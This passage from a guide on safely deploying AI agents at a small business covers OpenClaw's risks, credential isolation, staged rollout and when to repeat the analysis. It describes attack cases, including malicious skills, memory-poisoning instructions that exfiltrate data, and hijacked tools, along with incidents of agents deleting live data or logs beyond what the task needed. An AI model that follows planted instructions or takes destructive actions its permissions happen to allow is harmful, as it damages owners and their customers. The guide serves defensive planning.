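The team names the worst action the agent could take without asking how likely it is. Microsoft also ranks failures by severity and uses likelihood only to choose the response, because a one-in-a-million failure can happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. The shop handles 24,000 emails a year, so it would see such a failure about once every 42 years. A small team has a different reason to start with severity. It can find out in minutes what a password permits, but it has little basis for estimating how often an agent will misuse the password.

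### OpenClaw, a powerful agent for small users

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Unless its owner isolates it, it has the same privileges as the account that installed it, so it can open any file the owner can, including stored passwords and keys. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (14 May 2026) draws on the experience of Singapore's government agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

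OpenClaw began as a hobby project. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to it, over ten of them critical. Owners can extend it with "skills", instruction files that other people upload. Koi Security had found 341 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace by 1 February and 824 by 16 February.

IMDA advises against running one agent that does everything. An owner could instead have one agent for the calendar and another for code, so that a malicious meeting invitation can't affect the code. This only works if the agents don't share an account or a memory. IMDA therefore recommends giving each agent its own accounts and keys, used only for its job. The owner can then cancel one agent's access without locking anyone else out, and the logs show which agent did what. In a stricter version, the agent never holds the real keys. It sends each request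 with a placeholder, which a separate program replaces with the real key.

Where possible, the system should also enforce approvals, because an agent may ignore or lose track of an instruction to ask first. For example, an email account could let the agent save drafts but not send them. The owner should test both granting and refusing approval. If the owner asks OpenClaw to clean up a folder, it should list the files it proposes to delete, wait, and leave them alone if the owner refuses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote, adds that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

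Tests that cover one session at a time can miss attacks that use OpenClaw's long-term memory. In IMDA's example, an attacker plants an instruction to gather financial data in one place and a separate instruction to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they leak the data. Restarting the agent doesn't remove the instructions, so after an attack the owner has to rebuild the agent from a clean copy and check its memory. The evidence may be gone by then, because OpenClaw by default keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart.

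Two weeks later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency condensed this advice into separate lists for individuals and organisations in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). Only the organisations' list includes attempting forbidden actions, keeping permanent logs and routing outgoing connections through a program that controls them. A business with five staff falls under the organisations' list but may have nobody who can run such a program. It can still create separate accounts, move the logs and try the forbidden actions in an afternoon. If it can't do the rest, it should keep OpenClaw away from customer data.

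CSA advises organisations not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data, so the shop should not build its customer service agent on it. Neither agency gives figures on whether users who follow the advice have fewer incidents. But much of the advice is to remove access, and an owner can test directly whether the access is gone.

### Three agents compared

Suppose the shop is considering two more agents. A document assistant would answer employees' questions from the shop's shared folders but could not change or send anything. A coding agent would maintain the website and the order system and could release new versions to customers. The hours in the table are estimates based on judgement.

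| | Document assistant | Shop agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can employees learn things from it that they may not see? | Can an email extract money or another customer's details? | Can it reach anything that changes or deletes live data? |
| Worst action before limits | It shows somebody's personnel file to a colleague. | It sends a customer's address to a stranger. | It deletes the orders and their backups. |
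| Limits | Only folders open to all staff; plain-text answers | One order per session; refunds of 50 euros each and 300 euros a day | A test copy with invented orders; staff start each release; backups in a separate account |
| What the shop skips | Action tiers, staged release and large test samples | Outside review and a full threat model | Approval of each edit in the test copy |
| Hours before full release (judgement) | 3 to 4 | About 16 | 30 to 40, plus a day of outside review |
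| Finding that stops deployment | A restricted file appears in an answer. | A test email gets another customer's details, or a refund exceeds a limit. | A key within its reach works on live data, or a restore fails. |

The document assistant needs the least work because it has only one kind of action. It can still read private data, and a supplier's document in the folder could contain planted instructions. Limiting its answers to plain text closes the route that EchoLeak used.

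Most of the remaining risk comes from employees seeing files they shouldn't. IMDA describes how City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test its internal assistant for this. Knovel logged in with seven accounts and asked about four subject areas. The testers moved gradually from permitted questions to forbidden ones, such as a property employee asking about a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those authorised users received. They also gave the assistant partly correct descriptions of its instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

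The shop can use a shorter test. An employee without payroll access could ask ten indirect questions about salaries, such as what a 3% pay rise would cost. If the assistant can read only the folders open to everyone, it can reveal salaries only if somebody has misfiled a document, so searching those folders for "salary" may be more useful than asking more questions. The shop can skip a staged release because a wrong answer goes to a colleague, who can check it if the assistant names the file it used.

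The shop's staff spend perhaps one hour listing the agent's access, four setting its limits, one screening for data theft, one sorting its actions, four testing and two writing the page. The other three hours are for extra checks during the staged release. The shop skips an outside review because its own staff can test each limit. Staff follow the two paths that matter most, to the refund account and to customers' addresses, instead of examining all 38 combinations in the agent's STRIDE diagram.

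In the first stage, the shop agent only drafts replies, and staff correct and send them. Two weeks of this cover about 900 emails and add little work, because staff would have had to answer them anyway. If staff find no serious mistakes in the drafts, and read carefully enough to notice any, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of such mistakes, or seven bad replies a month. After that, the agent sends ordinary replies itself, then issues refunds of up to 20 euros, and finally up to 50. If it makes a serious wrong promise at any stage, it goes back to drafting.

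Singapore's GovTech introduced its coding assistants in stages, by user and by level of access. In October 2025, it gave two of them to its own employees, who could use them only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. It set up central logging and fixed problems during this period, before extending the assistants to other agencies and, later, contractors.

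The coding agent takes longest because somebody has to track down every key it could find. Dayos leaves software releases entirely to people. Anthropic promotes automatic approval for its own coding agent but still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. The shop's coding agent can therefore prepare a release, but an employee has to start it from an account the agent can't use. Before the first release, staff should delete the entire test copy and restore it from the separate backup, a test that PocketOS's backups would have failed.

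The employee also has to understand what they are approving. IMDA warns that people who build software by describing it may lack the expertise to review the code. If nobody at the shop can judge a release, an outside developer has to check every one, and the agent may no longer save money.

### How scrutiny goes stale

A safety analysis describes the agent at release, but people tend to give it more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's 2026 study of autonomy in practice found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

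Anthropic thinks experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. The figures fit this explanation but don't show whether users step in at the right moments. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the increase may have come from people changing a setting they never liked. People who complete 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than people who gave up early.

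This shift would be riskier at the shop. A programmer can watch the agent work and run the code to see whether it works, but nobody watches the shop agent answer emails at night. If staff stopped checking refunds before the agent issued them, they would learn of mistakes only from the Monday check and customers' complaints.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though it later fell somewhat. The rise was steady across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks may have contributed. A team could therefore analyse an agent for short tasks and, a few months later, be using it for much longer ones without having changed its permissions.

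An approval step doesn't guarantee that people use it well. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's test with paid developers is stronger evidence, because most of them approved a plainly dangerous command.

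Asking people for fewer, larger decisions may therefore help. The coding agent could ask for approval of its plan and of the finished release, and work freely in the test copy in between. The shop can also test its approvers. If staff haven't rejected a refund request for a month, a colleague could submit one that breaks the returns policy and see whether anyone notices.

Permissions can become outdated too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices at first because the logs attribute these actions to a trusted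 agent.

### Changes that should reopen the analysis

The team rarely has to repeat every step after a change.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The shop agent gets a web browser. | The access list, the worst action and the data theft screen |
| New credential | Somebody replaces the read-only database password. | The access list and every forbidden action |
| New model | The supplier updates the model overnight. | The tests on ordinary and awkward tasks |
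| New audience | The shop lets suppliers use the document assistant. | The whole procedure |
| New data source | Somebody adds a folder of personnel files to the assistant. | The data theft screen and the tests of who can see what |

Even a tool that looks harmless can need a careful review. In another invented case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company adds a scheduling component to its customer support agent without properly reviewing what the component can access. An attacker who takes over the component gets into customer accounts and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

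A new audience calls for the most work because the new users may not be people the team trusts. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its internal agents as much information as possible. When it built its first agent for outsiders, it gave that agent a separate memory with a selected set of data, and employees checked outsiders' messages before the agent saw them. The company expects to drop the message check as the agent improves, which would be a good reason to repeat the analysis.

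IMDA also counts odd behaviour, worse performance, new legal requirements and changes in the business as triggers for a review. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refined instructions, and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. A lighter review of access makes sense when only the instructions change, because new wording doesn't give the agent any new permissions. But the shop should still rerun its test emails after rewording the instructions, because one changed sentence about returns can affect hundreds of replies.

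Triggers only work if someone notices the change, so the person who reads the logs on Monday can also check which model the agent is using and whether anyone has added a tool or a key. This check will miss some changes, so the team should also repeat the whole procedure on a schedule. The interval is also a judgement, perhaps a year for the document assistant and three months for the coding agent.

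### Can tight limits replace analysis?

There is a good case for a team with little time to skip the analysis and just set tight limits. A cap of 300 euros a day applies whether a bad refund comes from a planted instruction, a misread policy or a faulty update, so the shop doesn't have to predict which it will be. Microsoft similarly expects AI systems to fail sometimes whatever the team does, and wants threat modelling to focus on limiting the damage rather than making the system behave perfectly.

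The PocketOS incident shows the main weakness of relying on limits. The company's separate test environment should have protected the live data, but the agent found a token that could delete that data. The Verge reports that the team had not realised the token could do this. The team could have deleted the token or kept it out of the agent's reach, but only after some analysis of what the token allowed.

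Some jobs also require access that is dangerous in itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file on a company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. To prevent this, the company has to notice that the agent never needs to touch the logs and block it from doing so.

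A small team that limits an agent can skip much of the work of predicting how it will fail, but still has to find out what it can reach. The shop agent has only four tools and a few credentials, so staff can finish listing its access in about an hour, whereas they could go on predicting failures indefinitely. The coding agent can open files and run commands, so the list of what it can reach may never be complete. For that agent, the shop needs both tight limits and a longer search for ways around them.

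Even within a complete set of limits, an agent can do harm, for example by telling customers the wrong returns period, so the shop still has to read the agent's replies.

### When to get outside help or not deploy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular outside reviews of systems with wide privileges. A small team can't pay for one every time it adds an agent, but it should consider one if the agent can change live systems, if nobody on the team can tell what its credentials allow, or if a mistake could do lasting harm to people outside the business, for example by revealing their medical details. PocketOS met at least one of these conditions. Crane said some of its customers could not run their rental businesses without its software.

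The team will get more from a reviewer if it asks a narrow question, because a request to confirm that the agent is safe is likely to get a general answer. The shop could give the reviewer its list of credentials and a day to find a route to the live data that isn't on the list. If the reviewer finds one, the shop should close it and look for others of the same kind before releasing the agent.

Whatever a reviewer thinks, the team should not deploy the agent if the worst remaining action would ruin the business or seriously harm a customer, or if a forbidden action succeeds and nobody can explain why. The team should also wait if nobody has time to read the logs, because several of the limits depend on a person noticing when something goes wrong.

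The six agencies are stricter, and say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the shop agent, which handles addresses and payments. But the agencies' examples involve much broader access than one order at a time and 300 euros a day, so the shop could reasonably decide to go ahead, and should record that decision in its safety case. A more cautious shop could keep the agent at the drafting stage permanently. Staff would then read every email before it was sent, and would still save some time on each one.

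The agencies also suggest looking for alternatives to an agent, such as eliminating repetitive work. If a third of the shop's customers write to ask where their parcel is, a tracking link in the order confirmation would answer most of them, and the shop would not have to analyse an agent for that job.
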